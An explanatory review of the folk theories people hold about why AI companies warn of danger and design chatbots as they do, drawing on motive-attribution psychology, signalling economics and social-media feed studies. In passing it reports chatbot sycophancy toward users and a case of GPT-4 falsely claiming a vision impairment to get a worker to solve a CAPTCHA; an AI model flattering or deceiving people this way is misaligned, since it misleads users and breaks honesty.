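# Public Beliefs About AI Companies' Motives and Their Effect on Governance

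## What folk theories are and which ones people hold about AI companies

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that many people use but very few can inspect. The public sees the products, prices and announcements, and hears leaders and staff at some of these companies warn that AI could do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. People outside the companies form their own explanations of why a firm would say this about its own product, and why the product behaves as it does. Researchers call these folk theories, which are informal explanations, true or not, that people use to make sense of a system and decide how to act towards it.

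The term "folk theory" comes from the study of cognition, where it refers to people's rough causal accounts of physics, illness or other minds, and often implies that those accounts are wrong. In *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission*, Labotka and Gelman (2022) counted an account of illness as a folk theory if it departed from scientific consensus without invoking the supernatural. They surveyed 238 US adults about COVID-19 or the common cold. Of those who explained illness by the spread of viruses, roughly 40% also held a non-viral theory, such as that cold weather makes people ill.

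Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use technology, borrowed the term "folk theory" and mostly dropped the implication that such theories are wrong. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) consider a folk theory good enough if it gets users what they want. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) quotes French and Hancock's definition of a folk theory as a "person's intuitive, causal explanation about a system" that guides what the person thinks about the system and does with it. Only this looser usage works for company motives, since no scientific consensus exists on why OpenAI or Anthropic acts as it does.

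A folk theory is also broader than a mental model, which is a structured picture of inputs and outputs that lets someone predict what a device will do. As Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) point out in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, folk theories include ideas about the builders' motives, such as the belief that a platform's goals conflict with the user's.

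### Operation and motive

A theory of operation is a folk theory about how a system works, while a theory of motive is about why the company behind the system built it or acts as it does.

Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, have held both kinds of theory. In 2025, many complained that it flattered them and agreed with whatever they said, which researchers call sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some users blamed the training process, in which human raters score the model's answers. They reasoned that raters like agreement, so the model learns to agree. This is a theory of operation, since it doesn't require anyone to have intended the flattery. Others believed that OpenAI had made the chatbot agreeable on purpose,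 to keep people engaged and paying, which is a theory of motive.

Evidence of how an AI product works rarely establishes why the company designed it that way. One user reported that an earlier version of ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, included the line "match the user's vibe". If the quotation is accurate, someone at OpenAI wanted the chatbot to adapt to its users. They may have wanted more pleasant conversations or longer ones, and the instruction is consistent with either motive.

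Some people attribute motives to the AI model itself. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative behaviour by large language models (the systems behind chatbots), credited the model with goals and social motives. Someone who thinks ChatGPT wants to be liked has a theory about the software but may have no view about OpenAI.

The closest concept in the older literature is "platform spirit", from *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021). It means a user's perception of what a platform is for, based on its stated mission, its conduct over time and what it lets people do. One of the study's 25 LGBTQ+ participants thought Facebook had become "more revenue-focused" and used it less. Platform spirit concerns a product's general purpose, whereas a theory of motive can also explain a single act, such as publishing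 a frightening test result.

### Distrust, cynicism and conspiracy theory

Distrust is doubt about a claim or a speaker, and people can have it without a theory of the speaker's motives. A reader may doubt the results of a company's safety test simply because the test looks weak. A theory of motive can also increase trust, because someone who thinks a company's engineers are frightened has a reason to listen to them.

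Cynicism is the settled expectation, held before a company has done anything, that its stated reasons hide self-interest. A theory of motive is about particular conduct, and evidence can in principle change its holder's mind, although a cynic will find theories that attribute self-interest to the company easier to accept than charitable ones.

A conspiracy theory explains events by the secret plan of a group of powerful people. Douglas Yeung, a behavioural scientist, suggested in RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023) that believing in one "requires believing in conspirators", and that large technology firms and government agencies make easy candidates. Most theories about AI companies' motives do not require a secret plan. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls that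 US cigarette executives met at a New York hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He writes that the heads of AI companies might have made a similar pact in 2023, but more likely they saw how powerful the talk of extinction was and pushed ahead. Such a pact would be a conspiracy, while the likelier explanation requires only that several people with the same interest notice it. His tobacco example also shows that an explanation by secret plan is sometimes correct.

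### Why experts and legislators hold them too

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that "folk" describes a way of explaining things, not the speaker's sophistication, though the word can suggest that only people who know no better hold such beliefs. Researchers and policymakers hold folk theories alongside their technical knowledge. Lin finds examples in the rules that academic publishers set for authors, two of which make a large claim about the mind, stating without qualification that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking".

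Experts in other fields also rely on folk theories. *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* cites research reporting that expert biologists under time pressure fall back on the intuition that plants are not living things. *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006) describes a belief among scientists and policymakers that nanotechnology would reach the same impasse as genetically modified food unless they did things differently. They had generalised from one case to a rule about how the public reacts, and they based their plans on it.

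Experts are especially likely to theorise informally about motives, because technical training helps little in judging them. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport assures readers as a computer scientist that firms can build useful products on this technology without fear of existential harm, and he calls their warnings "doom trolling". His training is relevant to the first point, but he is guessing about what the companies' leaders privately believe, as are the senators. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reported in September that Senator Chris Murphy had described the companies as in a "blind race to build a death machine first", which is both a theory of motive and a basis for legislation.

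### The main theories about AI companies

Four common theories explain what the companies say about danger.

The advertising theory is that companies talk up the dangers of AI because danger makes their products sound powerful. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) applies it to a famous story in which OpenAI's GPT-4 told a hired worker it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. OpenAI's published account omitted the human prompts that had led the model to do this, and the essay speculates that the reason is that such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy".

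The distraction theory holds that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Kayser-Bril dates this shift in attention to 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and politicians were discussing discrimination, information pollution and deepfakes. He argues that talk of catastrophe made those problems look small and made the companies look like the only ones able to control their creations.

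According to the regulatory capture theory, AI companies try to shape regulation to serve themselves, for example by shutting out smaller rivals. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode accuses AI executives of trying to scare lawmakers into passing regulation that the executives "get to write" and that burdens smaller and foreign competitors.

The last of the four, sincere fear combined with competition, is more charitable. In this theory, people in the companies believe their own warnings but build AI anyway because they expect a rival to build it if they stop. Axios portrays an Anthropic data scientist who watches AI improve all day and regards the danger as "a clear reality, not hype".

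Three more theories explain the products.

The engagement theory is that companies design chatbots to keep people talking. Noshin and colleagues found that some users explained chatbots' flattery this way, and some gave the same explanation for why ChatGPT often ends an answer by offering to do more. One of them compared these offers to the features of social networking sites.

According to the data theory, the product exists to gather what people type into it. Users of the music service Spotify had two main folk theories about its recommendations. One, an earlier relative of the data theory, was that Spotify is a social being that recommends songs based on surveillance, and the other was that it is a machine that users train. The American Psychological Association's guidance, quoted by Lin, makes the milder claim that the organisation running an AI tool will likely have access to whatever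 a user enters, without claiming that the tool exists for that purpose.

The final theory, secret weakening, holds that a company has quietly switched a chatbot to a cheaper model, or cut the computing power behind each answer, to save money. Users come to this conclusion when the chatbot's answers seem worse than they were a month ago. The theory involves more secrecy than the others, but it requires only an ordinary cost decision inside one firm.

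### Which can be true together

Several of these folk theories are compatible. The same warning about extinction can advertise a product, draw attention away from deepfakes and help the company get favourable rules, so the company does not have to choose among these aims. Pursuing engagement also helps a company collect data, because longer conversations produce more of it.

An AI company's warnings can be both sincere and a form of advertising, because people in the same company can have different motives. Bode describes engineers who have frightened themselves with their own creations and executives who see a sales pitch in that fear. One person can also believe a warning and notice that it helps sell the product. Sincere fear among a company's leaders would rule out the stronger claim that nobody in charge believes the warnings, but whether the record supports that claim is a separate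 question.

The distraction and capture theories are harder to reconcile, because they differ on what the companies want from legislators. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that the story of dangerous AI "helps keep regulators at bay", while Bode thinks it brings regulation on. A company can hardly intend the same warning both to prevent a law and to bring it about. The theories can both hold if the companies want light or voluntary rules about distant risks in place of binding rules about present ones. Kayser-Bril's account of Europe roughly fits this pattern. The President of the European Commission took up the language of extinction in September 2023, praised the American companies' voluntary rules in the same speech, and later pushed to water down much of the AI Act. But a critic who combines the two theories needs to explain which rules the companies want and which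 they fear.

There is a similar tension between the theory that companies maximise engagement and the theory that they secretly weaken their models to save money. Every extra answer uses computing power, so a company trying to save money has a reason to want less conversation, and one trying to increase engagement has a reason to maintain quality. A model that is cheap to run and flatters users would serve both aims. Still, users who pick whichever theory fits the day's annoyance can explain any behaviour, and their explanations are then no longer informative.

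None of the seven settles how dangerous AI is. A company can profit from a warning that happens to be true.

### Why outsiders have to guess

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that AI systems are hard to study because they are not transparent: "We don't know what their training data is." Nonprofits publish fully open models, she added, but these are less capable than ChatGPT. According to Axios, the large companies also work with new models weeks before release and see early training data on future ones months ahead, so their warnings often concern progress that neither the public nor the government can observe.

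Even after a product is released, users cannot see most of its parts. Lin explains that a chatbot consists of a trained model plus a system prompt, safety filters, memory, search tools and a rule for choosing among possible next words. The company can change these other parts without changing the model. Users see only the answers, so a user who notices a change cannot tell whether it came from a cheaper model, a new instruction or an unlucky run of questions.

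People can test their theories of how a system works by comparing their predictions with what it does. Popowski and colleagues asked 1,250 people to predict how 25 social media ranking algorithms would order posts. Participants did well, even with complex algorithms, when the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as they would have. People can't test theories about a company's motives this way, because several motives are compatible with the same output. The evidence that would distinguish between them, such as internal messages, budgets and meeting minutes, stays inside the company unless a court, a leak or a departing employee reveals it.

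The companies publish accounts of themselves, including system cards, which describe a model's training and failures, but these accounts come from the same companies whose motives are in doubt. Axios observes that almost every version of the companies' pitch sounds suspicious. People compare the praise for today's AI with their own modest experience of it, and they ask why companies that warn about future AI are racing to build it.

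Much of the research on folk theories comes from social media. For instance, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* drew ten folk theories from interviews with 40 Facebook users, who were explaining why a friend's post had gone missing. Findings about feeds apply only in part to AI companies, because those users did not have to interpret a safety claim, which is a company's public statement about how dangerous or safe its AI is. The main questions about the theories are how people come to hold them, whether they are accurate, and how they affect regulation, the use of AI and the credibility of safety claims.

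## Theories of how people infer a company's motives

When an AI company warns that its own product is dangerous, the public has to infer why. Psychologists call this motive attribution, which means inferring a motive from what a person or company says or does. They have mostly studied it with essays, advertisements and salespeople. Economists have a separate theory of when a listener should believe a speaker who has something to gain. None of this work began with AI companies, so its predictions about AI warnings are extensions of the theories, not findings.

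### The discounting principle

The social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people trust an explanation less when they can see another one. Pirok (1983), in *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle*, quotes his 1973 wording that the role of a cause "is discounted if other causes are also present". He meant events that any one of several causes could have produced alone. For example, a shop assistant might praise a coat because she admires it or because she wants a commission, so the customer learns little about the coat from the praise.

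Either fear or a wish to make the product sound powerful would be enough to make the head of an AI company warn about extinction. Kelley's principle predicts that someone who has thought of the commercial motive will be less confident that fear prompted the warning than someone who hasn't, even without evidence that the commercial motive played any part. A critic can therefore weaken a warning just by pointing out that it is good for business.

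The principle justifies doubting the sincere motive but not ruling it out, since both motives may be at work. In some experiments, however, participants who learned that one cause was present became confident that the other was absent, as if they had stopped looking once they had a sufficient explanation. A reader who makes the same mistake goes from thinking that a company's warning may be advertising to thinking that it is only advertising.

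Kelley also described the reverse effect, augmentation, in which observers infer a stronger motive when a person acts despite an obvious sacrifice or risk. How people interpret an AI company's warnings about its product should therefore depend on how they think the warnings affect sales. Bode sees the warnings as a sales pitch and discounts them. Someone who expects them to drive customers away has reason to think they are sincere.

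### Persuasion knowledge

Kelley's principle doesn't explain how people come to think of the selfish reason. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) addresses that question for advertising and selling. Persuasion knowledge is what people believe about the tactics and aims of those who try to persuade them. People build this knowledge over a lifetime and combine it with what they know about the topic and the persuader, as Nielsen, Bellger and Siems explain in *The Washing Knowledge Model*.

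The central idea is that people interpret an act differently once they recognise it as a tactic. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant whose page on the review site Yelp lacks its sanitary inspection grade. Someone who has never wondered why a restaurant might omit its grade may take the missing grade for a glitch, while someone who has may take it for concealment, even without being prompted.

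Advertisers don't normally tell customers that a product might kill them, so people who don't recognise such a warning as a tactic will probably take it as an admission. Once they learn a name for the tactic from a writer such as Newport, who calls it "doom trolling", they can recognise the next warning as a sales pitch, even if its wording is identical. The model therefore predicts that warnings will lose force as more people adopt the theory that they are advertising, whether or not the danger changes.

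The persuasion knowledge model also predicts when people will rely on such knowledge. Nielsen and colleagues cite Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that people were more likely to question a salesperson's honesty when the motive was easy to see, and less likely to use their persuasion knowledge when the motive was hidden and the situation taxed their attention. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, people also rely on persuasion knowledge more when they know little about the topic. Most people who read about an AI safety test know too little to assess it, so they judge the company instead, drawing on a lifetime of dealing with salespeople.

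People who learn to recognise persuasion tactics can come to distrust a whole category of messages. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes how people may generalise from a bad experience with one advertisement to the belief that "all advertising is untruthful", which is close to cynicism. Nielsen and colleagues describe one way companies react to such distrust, "greenhushing", in which firms hide their environmental good works for fear that people will accuse them of greenwashing. An AI company with a similar fear might publish less about its safety work, leaving outsiders with even less to judge it by.

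However, Isaac and Grayson (2017) ran four studies, reported in *Beyond Skepticism*, and found that drawing on persuasion knowledge could make people trust a message more if they considered the persuader's tactic credible. By that logic, people who recognize that an AI company is trying to persuade them might trust it more if it invites outside testers and lets them publish whatever they find, but not if it only issues a warning without evidence.

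### Suspicion

*The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) defines this bias as the tendency to infer someone's lasting character from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. For example, a reader might conclude from a chief executive's worried speech that the executive is a worried person, when anyone in the job might have given the same speech.

The social psychologist Steven Fein found that suspicion, which he defined as actively considering several rival explanations for someone's behavior, counteracts the bias. In a 1990 study he published with James Hilton and Dale Miller, participants read a student's essay and judged what the student really thought. They tended to credit him with the essay's opinion even when they knew he had been assigned his side. They were much more cautious when they learned that he had chosen the side himself but that it happened to please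 a professor he wanted to impress.

Applied to AI, Fein's work predicts that a suspicious reader of a warning will suspend judgement and look for more information, such as who gains from it. A cynic has already decided what the company's motive is. *Profit-Fueled Corporate Cynicism* (Barcellos and Emett, 2025) distinguishes cynicism about corporations from scepticism, which involves open-minded searching.

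*The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* reviews research showing that suspicion consistently makes people less inclined to assume that others are telling the truth, but has mixed effects on how accurately they judge. In some studies, suspicious participants caught more lies but also mistook more truths for lies. If the same holds for AI warnings, a suspicious public will be less likely to believe false warnings but also more likely to ignore true ones.

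Suspicion can also make people misread motives. *The role of suspiciousness in understanding others’ goals* reports an experiment in which pairs of people had a first conversation and one of them had to work out what the other wanted. More suspicious observers were less accurate only when the two people's goals clashed and the observer had attention to spare. In those cases, they inferred goals that were too negative. A critic studying a company whose interests seem opposed to the public's is in a somewhat similar position, although a press release gives much less information than a conversation.

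### The belief that profit and social good conflict

Many people start with a belief about how profit affects a company's conduct. *Anti-Profit Beliefs* (Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron, 2017) reports seven studies in which participants treated business profit as necessarily in conflict with the good of society. In the first study, participants attributed more bad practices to the large US companies they thought were more profitable (Jarrett, 2017, *We have an ingrained anti-profit bias*). *The Psychology of People Against Profit* (Bet On It) gives figures from an early version of the research. Across 40 firms, the correlation between perceived profit and perceived value to society was -0.62, where -1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The relationship was negative for 66% of participants and positive for 30%.

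A correlation like this could arise because people dislike certain large firms, so the researchers described hypothetical organisations and changed only whether they were labelled "for-profit" or "non-profit". In the early version, one of these organisations collected donated blood plasma and sold it to hospitals. Participants expected more harm and less benefit from the same activities when the label was "for-profit".

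Someone who holds this anti-profit belief will easily accept that an AI company would build a dangerous machine for money, and so may believe the company's warning about the danger. But they will find it hard to accept that the company gave the warning for the public's sake. Discounting makes the warning less persuasive, whereas anti-profit beliefs can leave people afraid of AI and turn that fear against the company.

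*To profit or not to profit*, which reports another seven studies, found that people interpreted profit as a sign of greed when an organisation had a prominent social mission. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they exist to benefit humanity, so the public may judge their profits more harshly than those of a software company that has never claimed a social mission.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the public views profit-seeking firms too negatively. They argue that people overlook how competition rewards firms for serving customers well. Rotterdam School of Management's *Why people distrust companies that make profit* (2018) describes how participants judged firms less negatively after being reminded that customers can choose between firms and share information about their reputations. Jarrett adds that, without any reminder, participants judged companies just as they did when the researchers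 encouraged them to assume that customers had few choices and no such information.

For AI, that pessimistic assumption is partly right. Customers can switch chatbots, but they can't inspect the models, and a catastrophe would also harm people who never bought anything from the company. Competition gives firms little reason to prevent harm that their customers don't see or suffer. The standard economic reply to anti-profit beliefs is therefore weaker for AI safety than for, say, the taste of coffee.

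Personal history also affects how people judge a company's motives. Harford (2025), in *The zero-sum mindset is no mystery*, writes that people who believe one side's gain must be another's loss "usually have a reason". He draws on research by the economist Stefanie Stantcheva, in which people who grew up with faster economic growth were less likely to think this way. The New Bazaar's *The Roots of our Zero-Sum Moment*, a podcast episode with Stantcheva, also traces the mindset to the experiences of people's ancestors. This history explains why someone expects the worst of a company, but it isn't evidence of what that company intends.

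### Cheap talk and costly signals

While the psychological theories describe how people judge motives, economists have asked how much a listener should learn from a speaker who has their own interests. They call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and nobody can enforce it. Cheap talk can still be informative, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that it can convey more when the speaker's and listener's interests match more closely. For example, a friend's warning that a restaurant is bad is more informative than the same warning from the owner of the restaurant next door, who has a reason to lie.

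A public warning about AI is close to cheap talk. It takes little more than a speech or a blog post, and a company that is frightened and a company that wants attention can both produce one. (It isn't entirely free, since it may scare off customers or encourage legislators.)

A costly signal is an action that reveals sincerity because an insincere actor would lose too much by copying it. The classic example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, in which a degree can reveal an able worker even if the course teaches nothing useful, as long as the degree is harder for less able workers to get. Spending a lot of money does not by itself show sincerity. An expensive advertising campaign costs a sincere company and an insincere one the same, and both hope to earn the money back.

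Thakor (2025) follows the same logic in *Organizational Higher Purpose, Employee Effort and Firm Financial Performance*, noting that a purpose beyond profit often requires financial sacrifice, "or else all firms would do it". For an AI company, the obvious sacrifice is delay, such as postponing the release of a finished model or the training of the next one. Waiting loses sales and gives a company that cares only about sales nothing in return, but it gives a company that fears its product time to make it safer. But a delay can lose few sales if the product wasn't ready or no rival was close behind, and outsiders often can't tell whether that was the case.

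### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observer should change a belief when new evidence arrives. In this case the belief is that a company is sincere, meaning that it would warn the public even if it gained nothing by doing so. The alternative is that the company is strategic and warns only when it expects to benefit. The rule is:

(odds of sincere after the act) = (odds of sincere before the act) × (probability of the act if sincere ÷ probability of the act if strategic)

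As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere, and expects sincere companies to issue warnings 90% of the time and strategic ones 60% of the time. Out of 100 companies of each kind, 90 sincere and 60 strategic ones would issue warnings, so 90 of the 150 that warn would be sincere. A warning therefore raises the observer's belief that the company is sincere only from 50% to 60%.

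If sincere companies delay a product 30% of the time and strategic ones 5% of the time, 30 sincere companies and 5 strategic ones out of the same 200 would delay. About 86% of the companies that delay would then be sincere, so an observer learns far more from a delay alone than from a warning alone.

| What the observer sees | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Belief in sincerity, starting from 50% |
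|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| No warning | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| A delay | 30% | 5% | about 86% |
| No delay | 70% | 95% | about 42% |

The delay is persuasive because strategic companies so rarely choose it. Most sincere companies don't choose it either, so the absence of a delay proves little. With these numbers, silence would be quite damaging, because nearly all sincere companies issue warnings. A company that dropped its warnings to avoid being accused of hype would look less sincere to this observer.

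The result also depends on the observer's initial belief. A cynic who sees a 10% chance that the company is sincere should raise that to about 14% after a warning and to 40% after a delay. Even after that large shift, the cynic still thinks the company is probably strategic. These estimates concern only sincerity, and a sincere company may be wrong about how dangerous its product is.

### When a theory of motive becomes impossible to test

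Suppose instead that an observer thinks a strategic company would behave exactly like a sincere one. If sincere companies delay 30% of the time, strategic ones also delay 30% of the time, to look responsible. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so a delay doesn't change the odds. An observer who began at 50% stays at 50%, and the cynic stays at 10%. A warning, a recall or a cancelled product wouldn't change their estimates either.

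If an observer assumes that a strategic company would match a sincere one act for act, watching the company can't test the observer's theory of its motive. A low starting belief in the company's sincerity doesn't create this problem, as the cynic in the worked example shows. The theory could still be true, since a clever enough company might copy everything a sincere one does. But nothing the company does can then count as support for the theory, so it is a mistake to cite each new warning as further proof of the company's cunning.

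A theory may also be untestable in one respect and testable in another. An observer can reasonably regard all warnings as uninformative and still learn from a delay, or from internal messages that nobody wrote for an audience but a court made public. One way to find out whether a critic's theory is testable is to ask the critic in advance what a strategic company would be less likely to do than a sincere one. The answer has to stay fixed, because if the critic names only a delay and then explains it as a publicity stunt when it happens, there is no longer any way to test the theory.

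Defenders of AI companies can make the same error. The theory that companies are sincerely afraid but have to compete can explain a warning, a delay, a rushed release and a broken promise. Unless defenders can name something a frightened company would not do under competition, they have no more evidence for their view than the cynic does.

### Where people depart from Bayes' rule

It can be rational to believe a company less after it warns about AI. Someone might think that strategic companies warn more often than sincere ones, perhaps because frightened people keep quiet to avoid giving rivals ideas. Under Bayes' rule, a warning should make that person more doubtful, even though the same rule could make someone with different assumptions more trusting.

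Other departures from Bayes' rule are real errors. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards had people guess which of two bags a series of coloured chips came from, and they changed their minds in the right direction but by too little. In 1973, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people judging from a short description whether a man was an engineer or a lawyer largely ignored how many of each were in the group he came from. Someone who judges companies this way would find a delay equally convincing from a firm with a record of broken promises and from one with a clean record. The first error makes people too slow to change their view of a company and the second can make them too quick, so Bayes' rule alone can't predict how the public will react.

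People who show the correspondence bias overlook that companies also give warnings for strategic reasons, so they treat a warning as stronger evidence of sincerity than it is. Others assume that if a strategic motive is enough to explain the warning, the company has no other motive, so they underestimate the evidence of sincerity.

Statements that any company could make, whatever its motives, also influence people more than the economic theory would suggest. In Barcellos and Emett's survey of 1,225 US adults, respondents thought about half of all public companies misreport their finances in a given year, far above the documented rate. Yet in one of the experiments that followed, people became less cynical after reading company statements of this kind, which promised to look beyond profit, even when they had just watched a video presenting profit as a gain at others' expense.

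## Interviews and laboratory studies of social media feeds

In most of the experiments on motives, participants judged essays, salespeople or hypothetical firms. Researchers in human-computer interaction have instead asked people to explain social media feeds, which they use every day. A feed is the list of posts that a site such as Facebook shows a user. The company's ranking algorithm determines which posts appear and in what order, and the user sees only the result. Most of this research is about how feeds work, but it also records when people begin to mention the company in their explanations.

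### Discovering the filter

People can wonder about a company's reasons for a choice only if they know it is making one. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, tested whether 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, knew that Facebook chose what appeared in their feeds. They asked each participant to imagine that a friend had posted something visible to all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in the participant's own feed. Of the 40, 25 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left anything out.

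Those 25 participants already had explanations for the posts they missed. They thought they had scrolled too quickly or visited too rarely. If a friend's posts never appeared, some assumed that she didn't post or had closed her account, and others that she didn't feel close enough to share things with them. These explanations are folk theories too, and the last one attributes Facebook's decision to the friend's motive.

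The other 15 had mostly worked out that a filter existed. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, seven had reasoned that there was too much material to show it all, and only three had heard about the algorithm from other people or the news. (Some gave more than one reason.) Awareness was not related to how long participants had been members or how many friends they had, but the aware participants were more active. All of them posted and had adjusted their settings. Everyone who managed a Facebook page or group was aware of the filter, since Facebook tells managers how many people each post reaches. The researchers concluded that people need to engage actively with a system to detect a hidden process in it. Awareness could also lead to activity, because someone who knows about a filter has a reason to adjust the settings.

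The researchers then used their tool, FeedVis, to show participants every post by their friends next to the posts that had actually appeared in their feeds. Fifteen of the unaware participants were very surprised, and one compared it to waking up in "the Matrix". Nineteen people, including some who had known about the filter, were dissatisfied or angry, and nine thought it wasn't Facebook's place to choose for them.

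The anger often faded within the session, which lasted one to three hours. By the end, 21 participants appreciated the filter, after seeing that many hidden posts were things like birthday greetings between other people. Thirty participants answered a follow-up email two to six months later, of whom 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before and six were less satisfied. One woman had stopped using Facebook because, she wrote, "I felt like I was being lied to."

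The FeedVis study is some evidence that openness calms suspicion, but it had no control group, and a quarter of the participants didn't answer the follow-up. The effect also depended on what FeedVis revealed, which was harmless material such as birthday greetings. If it had shown that Facebook was hiding criticism of Facebook, participants would probably have become angrier. An AI company that opened its files could expect a similar benefit only if the contents were just as harmless.

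The 62.5% figure is also old. DeVito, writing in 2021, cites later work suggesting that people had become more aware of algorithms and had many opinions about the companies that control them. The surprise did extend beyond one laboratory, though. *Folk Theories of Cyber-Social Systems and their Implications for Privacy*, a description of a Stanford research project, says that many people thought the feed was an unfiltered view of their friends' behaviour and were surprised when a Facebook experiment on the spread of emotions drew attention to the company's manipulation of what users saw.

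### Ten theories of one feed

Eslami and colleagues noted in 2015 that their participants also voiced theories of how the filter worked, but they left these theories for later work. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* reported its ten folk theories in 2016, again from 40 Facebook users who had seen alternative versions of their feeds. The two papers may well describe the same 40 people, so they shouldn't count as independent samples.

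Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* lists all ten theories with quotations from participants. The personal engagement theory holds that users see more posts from the people they interact with more. Under the global popularity theory, posts with more likes and comments reach more people. The control panel theory says that users shape the feed through their settings and by hiding posts they dislike. According to the randomness theory, Facebook shows a random share of each friend's posts.

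None of the ten theories, as Quartz describes them, is about Facebook's motives. The Eye of Providence theory comes closest to a view of the company itself. People who held it thought of Facebook as "powerful, perceptive, and ultimately unknowable". One of them had noticed very liberal posts from friends in his feed and concluded that Facebook could perceive his political leanings. But the theory doesn't include any view of what Facebook wanted to do with its knowledge and power.

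The researchers also tested an interface with "seams," or visible hints about how the algorithm works. Users who saw the hints could quickly develop theories. But when the researchers asked how they would change what appeared in their feeds, they relied on only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and the control panel. Both suggest something to do, such as liking a cousin's posts or changing a setting, while a person who thinks of Facebook as an all-seeing eye has no obvious next step. Eight of the 40 users could not think of any way to change the feed.

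A theory can be wrong and still be useful for deciding what to do. Quartz describes a 1986 study by Willett Kempton of how people understand home thermostats. Some thought a thermostat worked like a tap, so that turning it up further made more heat flow. They were wrong, but in some cases they used less energy than people who understood thermostats better. A theory about someone's motives is harder to judge by its usefulness, because people mainly use it to decide whom to believe, and someone who wrongly dismisses a company's warning may not find out for years.

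### How people build a theory

DeVito and colleagues studied how such theories form. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, in and around a university in the American Midwest, about whichever of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram they posted to most. When a participant made a claim about how the platform worked, the interviewer asked where the idea came from. Participants then arranged cards, each naming a factor they had mentioned, to show how they thought the platform decides who sees a post. Finally, the interviewer offered more cards with factors from earlier research, which participants could use or ignore.

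The process starts with these participants' goal of managing how they looked to others, for instance by seeming genuine or staying out of arguments. They then gathered information that might help.

Of these participants, 89% got some of that information from the platform itself. One noticed that his brother's Instagram recommendations mixed cats with wrestling videos, and guessed that the brother had once liked a post featuring the wrestler John Cena. An exchange student from Singapore concluded that Instagram ignored location, because posts by American friends didn't rank above those from home. Another participant saw a button for rejecting similar content and inferred that the algorithm takes content into account.

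Half of the participants combined what they saw on the platform with outside information, such as magazine articles and especially the opinions of friends and partners. This information could be less reliable than it seemed. One participant had suspected since high school that likes and comments shaped the Facebook feed, and felt sure once a boyfriend, who had got the idea from a Reddit post, said the same.

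Participants turned what they had learned into theories in different ways. Some added each new fact to the ones they had, while others checked one source against another before acting. Others filled the gaps by inference, drawing on beliefs about the company's motives. One Instagram user combined some observations with an assumption about the company's motives and concluded that celebrities and verified accounts appeared near the top of the feed because they made money for Instagram.

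That inference may well have been correct, but it rested on an assumption about profit rather than an observation. People could come to believe in the same way that an AI company secretly weakens its model to save money. Someone who is already sure that the company wants to cut costs needs very little evidence about the model to conclude that the company has weakened it.

People then act on their theory and keep revising it as they see what happens. DeVito and colleagues judged 17 of the 28 theories (60.7%) to be malleable. One participant with an elaborate theory of the Facebook feed claimed to understand only 10 to 20 percent of how it worked, and used three times as many factors after seeing the new cards. Eight participants (28.6%) had rigid theories and ignored the new cards, gave them low priority or accepted only those that fitted their theory. They tended to rely on their own observations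 and inferences, with little influence from other people. The researchers couldn't classify the remaining three.

Participants' willingness to revise their beliefs is encouraging, but it may not extend to beliefs about a company's honesty. A participant can easily change their mind about whether Instagram uses location, and may do so just to be polite to the interviewer. Someone who believes a company is lying also has a reason to reject any correction from that company.

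The sample is small even for identifying patterns among its own participants. For example, everyone who relied only on outside information had below-average internet skills, but judging by the percentages, this group had about three people.

### Expectation violation

Across the studies, users commonly start theorising about a system after an expectation violation, an event in which the system behaves differently from what they expected. For example, a Facebook user might discover that a close friend had posted important news that never appeared in the feed.

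The largest study of such a reaction is *Algorithms ruin everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017), which analysed 102,827 tweets from users protesting under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. The protest began after BuzzFeed News reported in February 2016 that Twitter was about to have an algorithm rank posts by relevance instead of showing them in order of time. The report was wrong, although Twitter did add some small features to promote relevant posts. The researchers classified about 10,000 of the tweets by hand and trained software to classify the rest.

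Of the hand-classified tweets, 68% were negative and only 77 were positive. Setting aside those that were off-topic or merely passed on the news, the researchers sorted the tweets by the kind of reaction they expressed:

| Reaction | Share of hand-classified reactions |
|---|---|
| General anger or frustration | 31.2% |
| A specific expectation the change would violate, such as following events live | 12.8% |
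| Complaint that Twitter was copying another platform | 11.9% |
| Resignation to the change | 8.9% |
| Accusation that Twitter was doing it for money | 1.5% |

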